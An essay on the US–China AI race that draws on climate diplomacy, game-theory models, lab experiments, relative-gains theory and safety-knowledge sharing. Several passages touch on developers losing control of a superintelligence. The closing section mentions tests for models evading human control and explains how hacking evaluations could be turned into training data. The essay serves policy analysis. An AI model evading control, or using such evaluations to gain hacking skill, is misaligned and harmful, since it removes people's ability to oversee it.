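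The −20 covers only the country's own losses. In the climate example, a government cuts emissions too little because it ignores the 85 percent of the damage that falls on other countries. A government that ignored every foreign death from an AI catastrophe might still have enough reason to hold back, because the catastrophe could ruin its own country.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, generalizes this calculation. Racing alone stops being worthwhile when the risk of catastrophe exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is what a country gains by winning and *D* is what it loses in a catastrophe, both compared with a world in which nobody builds the technology. If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. In the example above, winning is worth 4 more than shared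 restraint and a catastrophe 26 less, so the threshold is again 4/30.

The post is partly a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 dismissed the idea of an AI safety treaty. He asked how climate treaties had gone and called climate "a dramatically easier problem", because either side could break out of an AI deal and reach a decisive lead. But the formula does not include how bad it would be to lose. If each country is sure that the other will hold back, fear of defeat gives it no reason to race.

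Fear of defeat does matter when a country is unsure whether its rival will hold back. At risks of 20 and 30 percent, holding back makes sense if the country thinks there is at least a 43 percent chance that its rival will too. If losing is worth −10 instead of 0, which lowers the value of an even race from 5 to 0, the country needs to be 75 percent sure. It also needs to be much surer when the risks are near the threshold. With the original payoffs and risks of 14 and 22 percent, it needs to be 92 percent sure. So even if AI is a stag hunt, a deal may require a lot of reassurance, and how much depends again on how frightened the two governments are.

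### What the race models add

In the example, racing is all or nothing, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

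If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), where *e* is the enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, safety is one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero.

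Surprisingly, the chance of disaster in this model rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay in front. This complicates any attempt to copy climate diplomacy, where countries try to build trust by reporting their emissions. But the teams in the model have no agreement to keep, and where there is one, it may still be useful to know that a rival is keeping it.

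In that model, somebody always builds the AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, ask whether anybody should build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. They argue that if it could overpower any army, as people who want to race for it usually assume, a rival might go to war to stop it, its developers might lose control of it, and whoever controlled it could end democracy at home. A state that puts its survival first should therefore prefer that nobody build it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

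Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a state could still choose to race. For example, the United States might see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as an uncontrolled one, it will build. It would stop if it were confident that the chance of China building one was below 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt, and think imperfect checks on the other side could be enough to stop it.

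How confident each side must be that the other will cooperate depends on the payoffs. In one illustration, two cooperators get 10 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Cooperating then makes sense if there is more than a one in nine chance that the other side will cooperate. This is encouraging, but the threshold is low mostly because winning alone is worth so little in this example. A government that wanted dominance more than safety, or thought the danger exaggerated, would have different payoffs.

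The country that is behind may also have different incentives from the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how bad a catastrophe must be before a moratorium on superintelligence suits each state, assuming that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest where luck plays a fairly small part, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. Each state will pause if the other does once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and will pause even if the other races once the harm exceeds about 8.9 times that value. Between those thresholds, they are in a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

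The incentives change when one state is far enough ahead to have a 90 percent chance of winning if both race or both pause. The leader will pause whatever its rival does once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1. The laggard will keep racing, even if the leader has paused, until the harm reaches about 3.7, because racing is its only chance to catch up. The United States now leads China, so in this model China could be harder to persuade to pause.

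### Does a rival's recklessness excuse your own?

In the climate example, a country that makes the $50 cut loses $20 whether or not the other country cuts, so China's emissions do not make emitting any more attractive to the United States. With AI, if one country is already acting recklessly, the other's recklessness can seem almost harmless because the danger already exists.

The incentive to hold back depends on whether the risks add up when both sides race. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer 2026) models a choice between starting and not starting a process in which AI designs ever better AI. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to each player. If the damages add up, two players who both start get 1 − 2*r* each, so both gain when *r* is below one half. When *r* is between one half and 1, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better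 by starting but both end up worse off than if neither had. When *r* is above 1, neither has a reason to start, whatever the other does.

If the process is either fatal or harmless no matter how many people start it, a second racer adds no danger, and two players who both start each get 1 − *r*. There is then no prisoner's dilemma at any level of risk. When *r* is above 1, the game is a stag hunt, which Conitzer compares to a duplex that may be made of extremely flammable material and whose two tenants both like candles. Neither would light one if the other refrained, but a tenant whose neighbour has already lit one may as well enjoy a candle too. Conitzer thinks it would be crazy to end up in this position, but suspects that people could drift into it because they were used to lighting smaller candles. AI probably falls somewhere between these two versions.

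Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the most pessimistic conclusion, that rational players will sometimes race even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose, in the worked example, that the rival is certain to race and that a second racer adds nothing to the risk of catastrophe, *q*. Holding back is worth −20*q*, and racing is worth 5(1 − *q*) − 20*q*. The −20*q* appears in both and cancels out, so racing is better even if the −20 becomes −20,000. Tan calls this range of cases a "suicide region" and argues that smaller disasters would not scare the players into stopping.

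The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but they are strong. It assumes that the rival is going ahead anyway and that one's own restraint would neither reduce the danger nor influence the rival. Tan contrasts this with Abraham and colleagues' game, in which the players choose before the race begins. The United States and China are already racing in some sense, but they have not yet reached a point where neither can slow down.

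*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can pause and resume, choosing their speed at every moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At moderate risk, the firms may either race or pace themselves. At high risk, only pacing is stable, because a leader that is frightened enough will wait for safety research to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

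Tan and the optimists therefore disagree mainly about whether stopping still helps once the other side has started. If it does, greater danger favours restraint. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), another RAND publication, also suggests that adding cumulative existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

Tan also suggests making the winner share the prize. In the low-risk example, suppose the winner had to give the loser 3 of its 10. Racing alone would then be worth 0.95 × 7 − 1, or 5.65, which is less than the 6 from shared restraint. This would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without either country having to see the danger as greater. But someone would have to enforce the sharing, which might be difficult if the winner had a decisive lead.

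### Catastrophes in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether fear of a shared catastrophe makes people cooperate. The theory comes from Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. If countries know where a disastrous tipping point lies, and avoiding it is worth much more than it costs, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because a country that cheats brings the disaster on itself.

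Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for emission cuts. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, so a cheap chip lost its buyer 5 cents and earned the group 50, much like the $50 cut. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they could not spend, so that nobody would lose money overall. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged to buy a number of chips, but neither was binding.

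When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, 8 groups out of 10 avoided the catastrophe. A student's share of 15 chips cost €6 and, if the other nine bought theirs, saved the student €15. In each of the two groups that failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised. Another ten groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten succeeded.

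Other groups knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, and that a computerised wheel would pick it afterwards. All 20 suffered the catastrophe, including the 10 that knew the size of the loss. Sixteen had bought too few chips to have any chance of escaping. Students bought too few because most of the benefit went to others. Beyond 100 chips, each extra chip lowered the probability of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the buyer. With the usual 5 cents, the buyer got back 20 cents on a chip that cost €1, while the whole group gained €2. So each student wanted the others to buy more, and the game was a prisoner's dilemma again.

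The students in these groups bought far fewer chips than they proposed. When only the threshold was uncertain, they proposed an average target of 166 chips but bought 77. The groups that knew both the threshold and the loss proposed 152 and bought 151. Climate summits have produced a similar gap between targets, pledges and cuts.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to ruin cooperation. In their experiment, 500 students played with the same chips and a fixed loss of €15, under five different ranges for the threshold. Their theory predicted that cooperation would fail if the range was wider than 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the 95 cents that an expensive chip costs its buyer after the 5-cent return.

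| Threshold | Groups out of 10 certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 eliminated success entirely. Better climate science might therefore do little for cooperation unless it becomes very precise. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the real threshold can never get close to zero.

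One discouraging lesson from the experiments applies to AI. Because the threshold for losing control of AI could be almost anywhere, each further advance adds only a little risk, and a government can convince itself that one more is worth it. Two governments could sincerely agree that a catastrophe must not happen and still both cross the threshold.

More encouragingly, uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. Washington and Beijing may not need to agree on whether losing control of AI would kill thousands of people or everyone, as long as both think it would be bad enough to justify holding back and know roughly where to stop.

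Governments could also choose a stopping point themselves, and Conitzer mentions that a clearly defined red line could turn a gradual process into a sharp decision. But a negotiated line lacks the automatic penalty that made the known threshold work in the Magdeburg experiments, so other countries would have to punish any country that crossed it. For climate, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend measures like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which made staying out more costly than joining. The equivalent for AI might be access to advanced chips, which, unlike the atmosphere, governments can withhold.

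The laboratory game leaves out the rivalry between the two countries. A student who bought no chips saved a few euros but gained no power over the other nine, and had no reason to fear that one of them would use the savings to dominate the group. The students were also strangers playing once for about €30, whereas the two governments have dealt with each other for decades and have more ways to build trust and punish cheating. But either government might accept some risk of catastrophe to keep the other from winning.

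## What does it matter that AI brings military and economic power?

Suppose a deal would make the United States $4 billion richer and China $6 billion richer. Both would gain, but American officials who thought a war with China was possible might hesitate to sign because they worried about what China would do with its extra $2 billion. Political scientists call this a problem of relative gains, meaning how much one state gains compared with a rival. The problem is more serious for AI than for climate change, because AI could make a country militarily stronger as well as richer.

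### When states refuse a deal that pays

Grieco (1988) argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that exposing and punishing cheats is not enough to make states cooperate. He reasoned that because no world government protects states from one another, today's partner may attack in ten years, so a state has to worry about a lopsided deal even if everyone keeps it. Grieco was responding to scholars who believed that international institutions could secure cooperation largely by preventing cheating in this way.

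Grieco expressed the value of a deal to a state as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is how much the state minds a gap between them. The deal above is worth 4 − 2*k* to the United States, which would sign if *k* were 0.5 (a value of 3) but refuse if *k* were 3 (a value of −2). Grieco expected *k* to be much lower with an ally than with an enemy.

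One of Grieco's predictions fits AI well. He expected states to cooperate badly where industrial progress also helps their armed forces, because they have more to fear there. The rival school would expect the larger potential gains to make them cooperate readily.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) argues that a state's circumstances, rather than a taste for being ahead, make it worry when a rival gains more. In Powell's model, the most important factor is how much a state would lose by fighting. Suppose a deal gives one state 10 and its rival 20, and the rival could then use its new strength to seize 15. If the rival would lose only 5 in a war, it will attack. The first state would then end up 5 worse off than without the deal, so it should refuse. If the rival would lose 30 in a war, it won't attack, and the first state can safely sign.

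Nuclear powers have a strong reason to avoid war with each other, since either side would lose far more than it could gain. But AI might change that. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on, among other things, whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power. If a lead in AI let one country find the other's missile submarines, the leader would risk less by going to war, and the other country would have good reason to fear falling behind.

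*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that relative gains also matter less when more states are involved. A state that gains 4 while its partner gains 6 falls behind the partner but moves ahead of every state that gained less than 4. If there are only two states, it has no one else to move ahead of. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions did not address the realist argument, and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to care about a gap. Snidal replied with a further proof that the problem shrinks as the number of states grows. If Snidal is right, AI is close to the worst case, because no third country has models that match the American and Chinese ones. Relative gains should matter less in climate talks, where the two are the largest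 emitters among nearly 200 countries.

Snidal also found that concern about relative gains harms cooperation much less when the game was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In a stag hunt where a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 2, Grieco's formula gives a hunter 2 + 2*k* for leaving to catch a hare while the partner waits, because the partner gets nothing. If *k* is below 1, staying with a partner who waits is still better. If *k* is above 1, each hunter does better by leaving whatever the other does, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments that both dread an AI catastrophe might therefore still race if they fear each other enough.

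Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states will refuse a deal only if two conditions hold. The state that gains more cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength to extort further concessions, and the two states cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance between them. The second condition fails in the first example, because China could hand over 1, leaving each side with 5 and the Americans with no reason to refuse. Where both conditions hold, the usual remedy for cheating, cheating in return, may also fail, because the state that cheated first may by then be too strong to punish.

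### Who falls behind?

Emissions cuts barely meet the first of these conditions. A country that closes its coal plants has to pay for other sources of energy and may grow more slowly for a while, but it keeps all its ships and missiles. A rival that cuts less gains a small economic advantage, which takes decades to become large enough to matter militarily. When climate rules might have restricted the armed forces, governments protected their militaries. During the Kyoto talks in 1997, the Pentagon pressed for exemptions, and American negotiators obtained one for multilateral military operations.

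A slowdown in AI could reduce a country's economic output and military strength, and a rival that slowed less could use its lead to threaten it. It is also hard to slow both countries down without changing the balance between them. Suppose the best American models are eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Washington would prefer that both countries stop work for a year, because the gap would still be eight months when they started again. Beijing would prefer a ban on building anything more capable than today's best American model, because Chinese developers could keep working until they reached that limit and eliminated the American lead.

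Each side can therefore suspect that almost any proposal is a trick. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, thinks China benefits if it can slow everyone else down while it speeds up, because it is behind in AI models and hardware. China, in turn, has reason to worry that a pause would make American superiority permanent.

Disagreement about terms can prevent a deal even when both sides want one. In the 1950s, the Eisenhower administration found the arms race with the Soviet Union expensive but, according to Fearon, expected the Soviets to tire of it first. In a 1955 memo, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that America's greater military potential was its best bargaining power and that it should not give this up without getting enough in return. An American government confident of its lead in AI could easily reason the same way and wait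 for better terms while the danger grows.

### Guns and butter

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in the Lawfare article *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that restraint is harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Missiles have few uses outside war, and a country that cancels $10 billion of them can spend the money on hospitals instead, which gives it a reason to disarm. A country that cancels a $10 billion AI model also saves the money, but it loses what the model would have done for medicine, science and industry as well as for the army. They expect the civilian uses to be even more important than the military ones, and call AI disarmament a "nonstarter".

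Climate change makes a useful third case.

| What a country limits | Military strength | Civilian economy |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Falls | Gains the money saved |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | Barely changes | Pays for the cuts, but gets cleaner air |
| Frontier AI | May fall | Loses or delays large benefits |

Because AI brings both military and economic power, a country's defence and finance ministries might both oppose an AI deal. A defence ministry has little reason to oppose a climate deal, and a finance ministry has little reason to oppose a nuclear one.

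The argument is strongest against a broad ban on advanced AI. A narrower deal might sacrifice few of AI's civilian benefits. If developers stop their models from explaining how to make a pathogen, hospitals lose almost nothing. A delay does more harm, because a year's wait for a cure means a year of deaths it would have prevented, but the country still gets the cure eventually. A large enough catastrophe would also destroy AI's civilian benefits.

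Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to develop AI together. A model costs almost nothing to copy, so if the leading country always shared its best model, it would never gain a decisive advantage. But either country could secretly build a better model and share an inferior one. They therefore propose that both governments back a single laboratory, the best in the world, perhaps by merging companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. It would train one base model and adapt a version for each country. The two countries would also share the computing power for running models about equally, because a country that could run only one copy of the same model for every 10,000 the other ran would still be much weaker.

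The theory of relative gains suggests that Washington would refuse a joint laboratory. The United States leads in models and chips, so an equal split would do far more for China (*W* in Grieco's formula) than for America (*V*). The laboratory would reassure the two governments only while each was sure that the other had no better system hidden elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib think it would be more careful than companies in a race, which seems likely, but combining the best researchers and the most chips could also produce dangerous systems sooner.

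The National Institute for Public Policy also regards AI as a general-purpose capability, and concludes that arms control is the wrong tool. It argues that the real contest is over computing power, chip factories and talent, so treating AI as a class of weapon that inspectors can count and cap is a category error. Inspectors could still count chips, however. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the point that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why both countries are spending so much on it.

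### What the two governments are building

Official American policy treats AI as a contest for power. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race". According to *The Myth of the AI Race* (Kahl, 2026), the plan assumes that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered the whole government to adopt AI rapidly and strengthen its cyber defences. Three days later, a second directive required every national security agency to speed up adoption (Lackey, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*).

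Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, the project's leaders issued an internal memo with near-term deadlines for setting up the command, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

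Funding has lagged behind the announcements. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. But the $87.6 billion emergency request that the White House sent to Congress in June 2026 included $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail, and nothing specifically for the software that Trump's directives require. Lackey, who makes this complaint, works for a company that sells such software to the military. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the new command's start-up money is supposed to come from a bill that may not pass.

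China's main economic plan for AI, the "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025, sets a target penetration rate for AI devices and agents of above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. Xi told the Politburo in July 2026 that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system" (Varma 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). For Army Day on 1 August, the armed forces released footage of robotic wolves storming a beach with rocket launchers on their backs (Liang 2026, *PLA to mark 99th anniversary with equipment leap, combat readiness*).

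Chinese officers also want AI to help run a war. The head of the PLA's Army Engineering University recommended in a leading Chinese defence journal using algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, according to Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. This is hard to reconcile with the official line that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suspects that this promise, made in the army's own newspaper, may no longer hold.

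Nobody outside China knows how much it spends on military AI. A Washington consultancy estimates that China spent $158 billion on military equipment of all kinds in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, 2026).

Much of this has little to do with frontier AI. A robotic wolf does not need the most capable model, so a limit on the largest training runs would not prevent its use. But military planning is closer to what general-purpose models do, and according to Syzov, the United States has already used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran. The more armies rely on the models that worry safety researchers, the harder it will be to limit those models without also reducing military capabilities.

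### Is the race zero-sum?

De la Bruyère and Picarsic (2024), in *Cooperate or Compete?*, believe that Beijing sees AI as a zero-sum contest, in which one side can gain only what the other loses and no deal could benefit both. Both are senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. They expect China to offer cooperation on AI safety in exchange for American technology and data, sign agreements that hold American companies back, break those agreements, and then demand more concessions in return for future compliance.

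Their best example comes from nuclear power. In 2006, China signed an agreement that put a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse at the centre of its nuclear programme. They write that over the next decade, entities tied to the Chinese government stole the company's data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. This is a good reason to be wary of a joint laboratory, but a weaker objection to mutual restraint, which doesn't require either side to hand over its technology.

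They offer much less evidence that Beijing considers AI zero-sum. They cite Chinese commentaries that present China as a "formidable challenge" to American leadership, but a country can want to overtake its rival and still want to avoid a catastrophe. If wanting to lead were evidence of zero-sum thinking, the American action plan would be at least as good evidence that Washington thinks this way.

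The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, from mid-2025, puts most of the blame on the United States. It argues that American concern about powerful AI began with misuse by anyone and narrowed into an effort to keep China behind. It estimates that the resulting restrictions will cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, and adds that China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. The essay considers war the greater danger. If both governments believe that the first to reach AGI will dominate the other, whichever thinks it is losing has a reason to attack its rival's data centres, and neither can be sure who is ahead. Goldstein and Salib also fear a preventive attack by the country that falls behind.

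Events since then have given the essay's argument mixed support. The essay described the companies building China's most advanced models as civilian, with little or no connection to the military. That may still be true, but Syzov reports that at least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese armed forces have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips. The essay also raised the concern that the race would leave no room for cooperation on safety, but the two governments opened their AI dialogue in September 2026 while the race continued.

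Other critics doubt that the race has a finish line. Kahl points out that the United States and China are following different paths to leadership in AI. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions whether reaching AGI first brings a permanent advantage, though Graylin has written on this with the Cairo Review essay's author, so their views are not independent. If these critics are right, relative gains should matter less, because a country that falls behind can catch up and can still punish cheating. If they are wrong, that country may not get a second chance. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) observes that a game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma if one player can eliminate the other.

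A government that expects the AI race to have a permanent winner will refuse the same deals whether or not it is right. Some forms of cooperation might still survive. Babic and Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), compare AI to a stag hunt, a game in which both players gain most by cooperating. Part of the shared reward, in their comparison, is avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that begins because one side overestimates the other's threat. Preventing such a mistake doesn't weaken either country relative to the other.

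### The solar race

Climate policy has always involved concerns about relative gains too. In 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones such as China. In December 2014, a month after Obama and Xi's joint announcement in Beijing, the US Commerce Department decided on new duties on Chinese solar panels. In May 2024, six months after the Sunnylands statement, Biden announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars and higher tariffs on Chinese batteries and solar cells. The European Union imposed its own extra duties on Chinese electric cars that autumn. De la Bruyère and Picarsic describe China's dominance in solar energy as a threat to everyone else's energy security.

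This rivalry did not stop the climate talks, and it may have cut emissions more than the talks did. Governments that wanted to win the clean technology market subsidised factories, which made more solar panels and got better at making them. By a common rule of thumb, the price of solar panels falls by about 20 percent each time the total number ever made doubles. After ten doublings, a panel that cost $100 costs about $11. Falling prices can turn an emissions cut that costs $50 into one that costs $25 and pays for itself. *Notes from the other existential risk* gives China's clean energy build-out much of the credit for why some of the worst warming scenarios no longer look likely.

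A country that falls behind in solar manufacturing loses factories and jobs, but it can still buy the leader's cheap panels, which will work for 25 years or more even if the leader stops exporting them. The rivalry harms the climate through tariffs, such as the 100 percent tariff that keeps cheap Chinese electric cars off American roads.

Rivalry in clean technology helps because it speeds up work on the remedy, whereas rivalry in AI speeds up work on the systems that may cause the catastrophe. The closest climate equivalent would be two countries competing to burn the most coal, though that comparison leaves out the protective uses of AI that competition also speeds up. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a power grid's software for an attacker can also find it for the grid's owner. But a country that fears being second has a reason to skip safety tests, and an AI developer that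 rushes could lose control of its model, which is much worse than a manufacturer selling bad solar panels.

Countries could in principle also compete to sell the most trustworthy AI, making safety profitable as China did with clean energy, but this would be difficult at present. A buyer can compare two solar panels by their price and the electricity they produce, but it is much harder to tell which of two AI models would behave well in an untested situation.

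## Can safety knowledge be shared without sharing capability?

From the early 1990s, Chinese staff at an observatory on Mount Waliguan, in western China, filled flasks with air, and an American government laboratory in Colorado measured the carbon dioxide in them. Anyone can download the results. American and Chinese climate scientists have generally exchanged data this freely, because a record of carbon dioxide levels gives neither country an advantage over the other.

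The two governments were more careful with clean energy technology, which companies hope to sell. In November 2009, Obama and Hu Jintao, then China's president, announced the US–China Clean Energy Research Center (CERC), which worked on cleaner coal, vehicles and energy-efficient buildings. CERC had $150 million for its first five years, half from each country. Before work could start in any of the three fields, the participants had to agree on a plan for intellectual property. They promised to negotiate in good faith over non-exclusive licences for anything invented in a joint project.

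GAO's *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), a review by Congress's auditors, describes how one of these plans helped settle a dispute in favor of an American participant, which wanted to be free to license its technology to several Chinese companies. Its Chinese partner had wanted to be the only licensee.

By the end of 2015 CERC had supported about 1,100 researchers and produced 26 patent applications and 15 products. Some vehicle researchers saved months by pooling their battery tests, which are slow because testers have to drain a battery repeatedly to learn how it ages. Data from a Chinese power plant helped show that capturing carbon at an American one could cost much less than expected. American officials told GAO that the trust built through CERC helped bring about the 2014 climate announcement, though they were assessing their own programme. CERC had set no targets for its main measures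 of performance, so it is hard to tell whether these results were good for the money.

CERC struggled to get companies to share what they already knew. American participants shared inventions from outside the programme with Chinese organisations in only 3 of more than 80 projects. Several companies told GAO that they considered it risky to share these inventions with any potential competitor, and three had further concerns about China, such as whether its courts would protect them. Lewis (2014), in *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration*, found that very little of CERC's new intellectual property came from Americans and Chinese working together. Researchers drafted the first joint intellectual property agreement only in 2017, according to CERC-BEE's *CERC BEE Drafts Groundbreaking Joint IP Agreement* (2017), and it covered an open-source tool for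 auditing building energy use. *Gains from Collaborative R&D* reported preliminary findings that CERC had been less productive than expected, and that the two countries' different intellectual property rules were among the largest barriers.

So the two countries shared measurements easily and valuable methods reluctantly, even when the methods had little military use. But a leak from CERC would have done the climate no harm. If a Chinese company had copied an American sealant for draughty buildings, the American company would have lost sales, but more buildings would have wasted less heat. A leak of AI technology, by contrast, could increase the danger that the two countries were trying to reduce.

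### How a safety test can become a training course

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives tests of hacking ability as an example of safety technology that people could repurpose to train models to hack. To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers might write 500 practice programs with hidden flaws, plus software that checks whether the model got in, then run the model and count its successes. A developer who wants a model that is better at hacking could take the same programs and checker, let the model attack each program thousands of times, and train it on the attempts that worked. Developers already train models this way to write code and solve mathematical problems, and they need large numbers of tasks that a computer can mark, like the ones the testers wrote.

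Sharing a safety test can also give away techniques for making models more capable. Testers look for instructions and tools that improve a model's performance, because without them they would underestimate how dangerous it is. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions the instruction to "think step by step", which made models much better at many tasks. Some developers have since built it into their products.

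Other safety methods directly make a model more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This can teach a model to refuse to help build a bomb, but it also makes the model a better assistant. RAND notes that it works just as well for teaching Communist Party ideology. Researchers who study the inner workings of models, mainly to check that they are safe, have occasionally found ways to build more efficient ones. Those designs are no safer, but they especially help developers who are short of chips, as many in China are.

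Blomquist and colleagues, in their paper on AI safety as a public good, call this overlap the "safety-capability paradox". They list some safety work that is separable from capability work and some that is not. (Alignment, in the table, means getting AI to do what its developers intend.)

| Separable from capability | Tightly coupled with capability |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful or discriminatory output | Alignment research that requires an advanced understanding of AI |
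| Tests of safety properties | Tests that require sophisticated AI reasoning |
| Plans for responding to incidents, and documentation standards | Reliability improvements that raise performance |
| Tools for auditing and explaining a model's behaviour | Ways to supervise very capable AI that may also advance its general abilities |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | |

Tests appear in both columns, and the paper also treats work on explaining a model's behaviour in two ways. It lists tools for this as separable, but its main example of the paradox is research into how models work inside. Both could be right. A tool that shows which words made a model refuse a request reveals very little, while a discovery about how models store facts might improve the next model. Governments would therefore have to decide about each tool or finding separately, rather than rely on a list of approved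 topics. They would also have to watch for what the paper calls "safety-washing", in which developers describe advances in capability as advances in safety.

### What rivals could share

Bucknall and 21 co-authors asked four questions about each of four areas of safety research. Would sharing it advance the most capable AI in the world? Would it help a rival catch up? Would it expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid? And would it give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software?

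| Area | Example | Main risks of sharing | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country pushes standards that favour its own companies | Easier |
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a rival hides a back door | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A rival uses it to build more capable or harmful AI | Harder |
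| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | Methods improve a rival's models or reveal secrets | Harder |

These are the researchers' judgements rather than experimental results, and they vary within each area. For example, a test for false or biased answers reveals no military secrets, so rivals could work on it together even though evaluation in general is harder to share. The paper does not advise governments to avoid the harder areas.

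It also leaves out how much good each kind of cooperation would do. Protocols are safe to share largely because they record what both sides already know, which limits what either can learn from them. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks that one of the most valuable things the two countries could share is how to test models for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Such tests are a sensitive kind of evaluation, so some of the most useful safety knowledge is also some of the riskiest to share.

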